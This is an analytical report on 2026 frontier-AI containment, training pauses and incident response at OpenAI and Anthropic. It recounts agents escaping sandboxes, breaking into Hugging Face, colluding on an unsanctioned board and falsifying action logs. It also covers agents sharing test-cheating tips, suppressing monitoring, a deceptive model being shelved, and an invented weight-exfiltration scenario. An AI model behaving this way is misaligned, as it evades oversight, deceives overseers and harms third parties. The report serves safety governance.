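The check happens where the model runs, so researchers do not have to remember to include a stop function in their programs. Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. An outage therefore halts frontier research, which gives the company a strong reason to keep the system working. If the software instead allowed requests during an outage, models would keep running with no central way to stop them, and nobody might notice for some time.

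The 35 seconds cover only the last step. If a model's activity took 30 minutes to trigger an alert and staff took another 30 minutes to judge it, the model could continue for an hour and OpenAI would still meet its targets. Some jobs should stop sooner, since OpenAI says it now halts work automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

### From research to internal use and release

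OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company changes its protections as a model moves towards public release. It combines four protections: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. How much it relies on each one varies by stage, and a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The table is based on 日本時事新聞's account.

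| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work outside those environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI considers especially strict isolation necessary during research, for three reasons. The models have not finished their safety training. Experiments can be much larger than anything customers run. For example, the company used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. The company says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage.

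Internal deployment gives a model much more access. Employees might use it through an internal version of ChatGPT, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, staff test the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of earlier programming work to see how the new model tends to behave in the same situations, which should be more realistic than an artificial test.

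The model also gets the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have. Employees who use OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, are in principle required to use an automatic reviewer that judges risky actions and sends them back to the user. Monitoring continues, especially for models taking data out of the company or sending confidential information where it should not go.

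Such tests can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for tasks that take a long time. The model failed in ways that none of the existing tests had covered, and OpenAI paused access to it. Before restoring limited access, staff used the failures to write new tests, began monitoring the whole course of a task instead of single actions, and gave users more control. OpenAI takes this as support for introducing models gradually. That seems right, but gradual introduction is safe only if the first failures are small enough to recover from, and they might not be if a model has access to a company's source code and infrastructure.

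At release, the number of users and situations grows quickly, and some users will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI adds safety tests, automated attacks on its safeguards and, for its most capable models, testing by outside organisations. It also reviews the alerts from internal use to see whether the model's behaviour has changed, so it can learn from months of employees' work with the model before outside users get access.

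### Anthropic's approach, and the limits of monitoring

Anthropic relies on similar isolation and monitoring internally, but its commitments on internal use differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI reviews a model's safety before employees can use it outside isolated environments. Anthropic's current policy mainly requires it to publish an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model within 30 days.

A review beforehand can prevent harm, while an analysis published afterwards mainly lets outsiders judge a decision the company has already made. But outsiders can read and dispute Anthropic's analysis, and they have no similar way to tell how demanding OpenAI's internal review is. A developer could both review beforehand and publish an analysis afterwards. This comparison covers only the companies' stated practices, and either may do more internally than it has publicly promised.

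Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has kept its models fully contained. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models gained access to real organisations during tests, according to eWeek. Monitors at both OpenAI and Anthropic have missed behaviour that staff discovered only later, and recent models are generally harder to oversee than earlier ones. OpenAI therefore now tests how easy a model is to monitor, during training and before release. A model that writes down its intentions, for example, is easier to monitor. If a future model did badly on those tests, OpenAI would have to rely more on isolation, but it concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone cannot contain its most capable models.

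## Delaying or stopping training and release

A developer that does not trust its safeguards can delay training or release until they improve. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this several times in 2026. News reports called nearly every case a pause, although the cases ranged from delaying a product launch to stopping most of the training of a company's newest models. A pause holds back work that would otherwise go ahead and, unlike a cancellation, lasts only until some condition is met.

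### Four kinds of pause

| Kind | What stops | What usually continues | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding one release | Public access to a finished model | Training, and often the company's own use of the model | Customers who wait, and the company through lost sales |
| Stopping one training run | Work on one future model | Other training, research and sales | The research team, and later the customers for that model |
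| Halting a class of work | One type of work, such as tests of hacking ability, on any model affected | Everything else | Staff who depend on that work, including safety researchers |
| Stopping development | Training of all more capable models | Sales of existing models | The whole company, its investors, and people who would benefit from better models |

Delaying a release protects the public from misuse of the model, but not from what the model might do inside the company. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. A company can keep using a model during such a delay, so it loses sales but not necessarily research progress.

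Stopping a training run is harder for outsiders to notice. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so they can usually restart from the last copy and use the chips for other work during the pause. Customers notice the delay months later, if at all. When OpenAI paused some training in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

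Halting a class of work can also stop safety research. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own evaluations too, after its models took unauthorised actions in tests. This was a sensible precaution, but while it lasted, Anthropic and outside testers learned less about how dangerous those models were. In August, OpenAI tried to limit the interruption to safety and alignment work by moving that work into its newly secured environments first.

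No frontier developer is known to have stopped development altogether in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that neither was stopping. A company that did stop would keep paying for most of its staff and computing power while its rivals improved. Pausing some training for two weeks would cost it far less than stopping all training for a year. OpenAI already had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the three months to June, or almost $950 million a week, on revenue of $6.7 billion, according to figures from investors that Liu cites.

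### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Staff had used the time to strengthen the company's research environments, test them by attacking them and extend monitoring. OpenAI gave no dates for the pause and described it as over, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Before going ahead with that run, the company wanted to use smaller training runs and tests to study how the models behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment.

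The trigger for the two-week pause is unclear. In its post, OpenAI attributes its new urgency to its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July and to the finding that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. However, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also notes that OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing at Critical.

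But OpenAI's post dates the Astra finding to 7 August, the day the company made it public. If two full weeks had passed by 18 August, the pause began by 4 August, so the finding cannot have prompted it. The framework better explains what OpenAI did next. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The difference matters because outsiders can anticipate the next pause if it follows from a published rule rather than managers' case-by-case decisions.

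OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, five days after an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox. Hours before the pause, the company disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. In one, agents found developer keys for accessing Department of Education data. In the other, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents did not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

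On 23 October, four weeks later, OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Some of the work may have restarted before the announcement. It is also unclear whether the resumed training includes the large run on hold since August, so late October is only the best available estimate of when that run could have gone ahead.

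In the same week as the second training pause, OpenAI held back a release. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Of the 2026 pauses, this came closest to how an evaluation gate should work, because the company tested the model against a standard and withheld it when it failed.

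### Anthropic's pauses and the six-week delay

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July. In one of these incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

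A pause of several weeks from late July would have lasted until mid-August or later, so Anthropic's was probably still under way, or only just over, when the company suggested that it did not need one. The two statements could both be true if the pause had given staff time to improve the guardrails. But nobody outside could have known at the time that Anthropic was pausing, so the pause gave rivals no reason to slow down too.

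Amodei announced further delays on 30 November, but news reports disagree about what Anthropic delayed by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says it was a model's public release. TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), reports that Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also describes a training delay.

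The second version is more likely to be right, because Amodei describes the hold on releases separately and gives it a different condition. Johnson quotes him as writing that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which were not yet good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in general releases. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

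Anthropic delayed a training run, held back releases and restricted internal use. Only the training delay had a date. Amodei said the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Delaying a run before it starts is less disruptive than pausing it midway, since no half-trained model sits idle. It also delays every later step for that model, so it protects against dangers inside the company as well as misuse after release.

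### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made these decisions without a general promise to pause. Until February 2026, its RSP committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, published on 24 February, removed that commitment.

The old promise had an exception, which GovAI traces through the policy's versions. The first version, from 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US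 government for regulation. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

Anthropic still makes some commitments regardless of what its rivals do, including keeping at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding and include security at RAND's fourth level and, at certain capability thresholds, a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic no longer promises, as it did under its old policy, to write an affirmative case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

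Some commitments depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a substantial lead over its rivals, it promises to hold itself to its original commitments, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.
- If other leading developers adopt the stronger safeguards, Anthropic will adopt them too.
- If there is strong evidence that a competitor has a more effective safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, provided the cost is comparable.

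None of these requires a pause when a close rival has weaker safeguards. The promise that depends on a lead can also lapse during a pause, because pausing shrinks the lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and counts anything over three months as a substantial lead. If it paused for three months while its rivals continued, the promise would no longer apply, even if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic itself also judges how far ahead it is, although rivals do not publish what their unreleased models can do.

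GovAI also notes that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors fell short. It now starts with weaker ones and raises them if its competitors do well or fall far behind. The two policies could in theory lead to the same safeguards, but in practice Anthropic now needs a reason to strengthen its safeguards, whereas before it needed a reason to weaken them. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not meet the commitments that remain unconditional.

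### Does stopping alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's case for the change is a collective action argument, meaning that each company acting alone cannot achieve what all of them could achieve together. It runs as follows:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If only the careful developers stop, the others continue and the least careful set the pace.
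3. A careful developer reduces risk more by staying at the frontier than by falling behind, because it can do better safety research and has more influence.
4. An unconditional promise to stop may therefore raise the total risk.

The benefit of stopping depends most clearly on other developers in the case of misuse, because a criminal whom one company turns away can try another company's model. It depends on them much less in the case of accidents inside a laboratory. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 1% chance each year of losing control of a model it is training. The chance that at least one of them does is about 4.9%. If one company stops, the chance falls to about 3.9%, even if the other four carry on as before. The argument that others will continue anyway is therefore a better reason to keep selling a model that others can match than to keep training one that the company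 may not be able to contain. Most of the training pauses of 2026 were about containment.

Whether the least careful developers set the pace depends on how long the careful ones stop. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks, and neither company visibly fell behind. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, which was so heavily used that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. But the two companies paused at roughly the same time in the summer, so neither faced the full disadvantage of stopping alone. A careful company that stopped for a year would probably fall well behind, as the argument predicts, though the evidence from 2026 does not test this.

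Rivals may also slow down in response to a pause. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing over which was more attentive to safety. In September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic had each had serious incidents, so one company's pause was not necessarily a response to the other's.

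The claim that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier is the hardest to test. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Transformer that if the company stopped while others went ahead, it would lose its credibility to talk about risk. GovAI suggests that a pause could instead add to Anthropic's credibility by showing that it took the danger seriously, and might push others to solve the collective problem. A company that gives up revenue because of a risk is more believable than one that publishes a report about the risk and carries on. But the company would also need to remain important enough for people to listen, so Kaplan's argument gets stronger the longer a pause lasts.

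Amodei (2026) makes a broader version of the claim in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company can have some of this influence from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. That is a poor trade if the practices are still inadequate, as he believes. Amodei's account of his recruits is some evidence that companies copy good practices, but it does not show that the benefit of the copying outweighs the harm of the acceleration.

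The conclusion that an unconditional promise "may" raise risk is modest enough to be plausible. But the promise in the old RSP was conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic respond to careless rivals, so the argument alone does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the promise.

GovAI gives a qualified defence of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed this would leave it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. GovAI prefers the last option, mainly because it is more honest. However, its first reaction was negative, and it still thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release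 models with unacceptable risks.

This is a fair defence of candour, but it does not fully answer critics who said that Anthropic had broken its word. They complained that the company had let its promise look more binding than it was, and GovAI agrees that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Strictly speaking, Anthropic withdrew the general promise rather than breaking it, but such a promise gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it just when keeping it becomes burdensome.

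GovAI was less worried about the loss of Anthropic's pledge to pause because it already thought the company was unlikely to do so. Within months, Anthropic paused without a pledge requiring it to, while reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. The pledge was therefore not necessary for a pause lasting weeks. However, Anthropic acted after its models had taken unauthorised actions, whereas the pledge was meant to work before anything went wrong.

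If the problem is collective, the obvious remedy is collective too. GovAI argued that Anthropic's own reasoning meant it should press harder for regulation, which the company has since done. Amodei and more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In September, however, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

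### What would make a pause rule credible

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A predictable rule for pausing needs a clear trigger, someone responsible for acting on it, and a condition for resuming.

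OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts comes closest on the first two, because it specifies an event, a time limit and the staff expected to order the pause. But it covers individual activities, and OpenAI has published nothing so exact about when it would stop a whole training run. The September incident, when staff needed two and a half hours, showed that even a clear rule depends on equipment and people performing as expected.

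The conditions for resuming are weaker. OpenAI's September condition was that it be "confident" in its additional safeguards, and Anthropic's November condition was that it be "satisfied" with its progress. In both cases the company that wants to continue decides when it has done enough. OpenAI's condition for its largest run in August was better because it listed the kinds of evidence the company wanted, though not how much would be enough. Anthropic's January date is useful because it gives outsiders a time to ask what has changed. Without a condition as well, the date would let training start whether or not the safeguards had improved.

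A published trigger would also make it harder for a company to disguise an ordinary setback as caution. Liu reports that some commentators suspected companies might use safety pauses to explain away training runs that had gone badly. They also asked what evidence outsiders would see that OpenAI had finished its safety work. Nothing in the August announcement could settle these doubts. An outside evaluator with access to the company's systems could at least check that the company had stopped the work it said it would pause, and that the promised safeguards existed before that work restarted.

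Amodei would go further and give the government part of the decision. He discusses two ways to slow AI, capping the computing power used for AI research and blocking new models until matching safeguards exist. He is more "enthusiastic" about the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. He suggests that a new law could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence determine when a pause is warranted. He offers no comparable rule for halting all development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, and writes only that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

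On paper, the old RSP required a pause if a model reached a capability level without the required safeguards, and let work resume once those safeguards were ready. Its weakness was that Anthropic decided whether a model had reached the level, knowing that the answer might stop its business. The more a pause would hurt a developer, the more tempted it is to find that the trigger has not quite been met. This is a reason to have someone else decide whether it has been met, and to make the first step small enough that staff will take it while they are still unsure. Stopping one experiment for a day is easier to order than stopping a company's main training run, and it may prevent an incident that would make the larger pause necessary.

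## Detecting, handling and reporting incidents

Staff can stop a problem early only if they notice it, recognise how serious it is and reach someone with the authority to act. Incident response is the set of procedures for doing this and for later investigating and reporting what happened.

### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or a failure of the controls around it, causes harm. In a near miss, the same kind of failure causes no harm, either by luck or because another safeguard worked. A critical safety incident is a legal category for events serious enough that a law such as California's SB 53 requires the developer to report them.

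A security breach is unauthorised access to computers or data. In an AI safety incident, a model's behaviour, or someone's use of its dangerous abilities, contributes to harm. If criminals use a stolen password to copy a chatbot company's customer list, that is only a security breach, because the company's models played no part in the theft. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which was a security breach for Hugging Face and an AI safety incident for OpenAI.

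The distinction affects the response. A security team knows how to shut out an intruder and replace stolen passwords, but it may not ask why a model tried to get in or whether the same model will try again in the next experiment.

Some events are hard to classify. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent with access to a user's computer that changed its settings until the machine stopped working. That was an AI incident, but nobody had broken in and the damage was small. In an April 2026 test, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had to escape from an isolated environment and contact the researcher who had set the challenge, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The test was successful in that the model did both, but it then went further than the task required and reached the wider internet,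 which looks more like a near miss.

The German wiki incident is even harder to classify. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, and Fortune (2026) reports that they used it to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. An AI-written entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classifies the event as having caused harm because it disrupted the site (OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026)). The entry does not represent the OECD's official view. OpenAI called the event misalignment. The harm to a disused website was slight, but the event was worrying mainly because many agents were acting outside their developer's control, which a definition based only on harm would miss.

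### OpenAI's response plan

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents. It has published only a summary of the first, in its Frontier Governance Framework, which sets out the following steps.

1. **Detection.** Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and from staff who review activity on and off OpenAI's platform.
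2. **Triage.** Staff decide whether the event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know.
3. **Containment and investigation.** Response teams limit the damage if necessary, and establish the root cause, the scope and the impact.
4. **Longer-term repair.** Staff address the root cause, and may hold a retrospective "if needed" to record lessons and unfinished work.
5. **Outside reporting.** The company checks whether a law requires a report, and whether it should tell anyone else.

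These steps are sensible, but the summary omits the definitions of severity levels and the required response times that would show how demanding the plan is. The retrospective is optional, even though lessons are most of what a company can gain from a near miss. OpenAI also plans to use the investigation and repair work to prepare a legal report, which is difficult if the report is due in three days and the investigation takes a month.

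After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was adding a protocol for misalignment to the plan. The protocol will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also set out which teams must take part and who can stop an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Anthropic does this in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The risk reports it publishes under that policy also serve as a kind of public retrospective. Anthropic used them to disclose its lapse with contractors' chats four months after the lapse ended.

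Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework deals mainly with models that reach a dangerous level of ability, and includes plans for responding when one does. In the February 2025 version, the company aimed to inform governments if a model reached such a level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This could warn governments before any harm occurs, but it would not cover a less capable model that had already misbehaved.

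### Who must be told, and how fast

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

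The fourth kind of incident does not require any harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline. The EU Code of Practice sets deadlines that vary by the kind of harm.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
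| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | State office for frontier AI | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
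| Urgent danger | 24 hours, to an authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same first deadline of 72 hours | Covered by the deadlines above |
| Later reports | The developer may amend its report | Not a central feature of the act | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

The following incident is invented. On Monday 1 March 2027, staff at a large developer discover that a coding agent has switched off the monitoring of its own work and copied its model's weights to a rented server in Germany. Nobody was testing it for this behaviour. Staff shut down the server that evening, and nobody is hurt.

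In California, neither the copying nor the loss of control is reportable without a death or injury. The deception probably is, if the company concludes that it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the report would be due by 16 March. In New York, staff would have to make much the same judgement, and if they made it on the first day, the report would be due by 4 March. The EU Code explicitly treats a model's copying of its own weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company should report it to the AI Office by 6 March.

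If the agent had switched off the monitoring but failed to copy the weights, the EU Code might not require a report, while the two state laws still could. If the copied model had then shut down a hospital's systems, the deadline could fall to two days in the EU and 24 hours in California.

A near miss is plausible. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether this met California's definition depends on how much it increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI is the first to judge.

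### Hugging Face: the warnings before the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well two of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on them escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The prototype carried out most of this activity.

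OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that the company had at least three earlier chances to act.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed cases of unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy activity by agents brought down an internal service, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access the next day.

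A team inside the company saw signs in May that agents had been communicating, but the company failed to pass this information on, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that it had happened or why it mattered. The decision on 27 June was an error of judgement, at least in hindsight. The July response was quick and competent by the standards of ordinary security, but responders seem to have treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. They repaired the server, and the company then ran more tests with models that had learned to misuse it.

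OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. Detection was also not the only problem, since staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue.

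### Who noticed, and what was affected

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, stopped the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that the company did not yet know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its own research systems, where agents had gained high-level access. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and it recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

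OpenAI therefore learned of its models' attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, through an alert about something else. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is accurate for the activity on OpenAI's systems, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected the attack on Hugging Face. The link to OpenAI would probably have emerged anyway, because Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of an OpenAI system in their evidence.

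The agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service, gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached its released software. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected. In late July, OpenAI said the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

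Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, and it bore much of the burden. If the agents had chosen a company with weaker defences, the models' developer might have been the only one able to notice.

### What OpenAI halted

On 20 July, responders stopped the running ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and sharply restricted the research environment's network access. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the prototype's family of models and had locked away the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found one more saved version from the same family, still in light use, and shut it down.

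The first steps were fast, but finding and stopping the last known version took nine days. Different teams at a large research company may be using many copies of a model, and staff can't stop a copy they don't know is running. OpenAI's later central stop system addresses this problem. After the emergency, the company also isolated its research models more strictly and paused some training.

### METR's findings on scale and motive

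OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent a total of six days at the company's offices. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

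About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the account of what they had done, though only on a small scale. This is a problem for incident response because investigators rely on such records to find out what happened.

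METR also corrected OpenAI's July statement that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions. It concluded that they likely broke in mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could pass without completing the tasks properly. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined it anyway.

The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had only wanted the answers. But if impossible tasks and a strong drive to pass can lead agents to attack anything that might reveal how they are scored, the developer also has to repair its tests and change what its training rewards. METR's account fits the evidence better, partly because its researchers had the agents' messages and reasoning. However, they had to delegate much of the reading to AI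 agents that were often unreliable, and the data did not capture all the activity.

METR did not investigate OpenAI's response. The agreed scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. Outsiders have examined the agents' behaviour in some detail, but the account of who at OpenAI received which alert, and what they decided, therefore comes almost entirely from the company.

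According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further and establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people and whether they would have done something worse under other conditions. It also wants investigators to trace the behaviour to its root cause, perhaps a particular training run, and judge whether the planned fixes would address it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first investigation to establish the basic facts.

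### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident one day after it linked its models to the attack. Its first account referred to a "pre-release model", but a week later OpenAI clarified that this was a research prototype it had never planned to release. Early mistakes like this are acceptable in a fast disclosure if the company corrects them openly, as OpenAI did here.

OpenAI handled the wiki incident less well. When it confirmed the incident in September, it did not say when it had learned of it. It argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour and said it was "past time" to define one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. This argument has some basis, because the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and thousands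 of posts on a disused wiki do not clearly amount to either. But OpenAI could have told the public about the incident without an industry standard.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary policy for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, together with six reports on behaviour it had seen over the previous six months (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). It also introduced a process for staff to report safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The policy covers which examples OpenAI will report and what each report will include. It fills part of the gap left by the law because it can cover strange behaviour that harmed nobody. Its main limitation is that OpenAI decides what qualifies, and nobody outside the company can see the cases it leaves out.

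OpenAI's later documents treat incident response as a permanent part of its safety work. Its September guidelines on safety cases devote one of their three parts to investigating misalignment incidents, and its November account of its risk management includes incident response and disclosure alongside its other protections. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to set safety and security requirements for developers, citing its own incident as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards.

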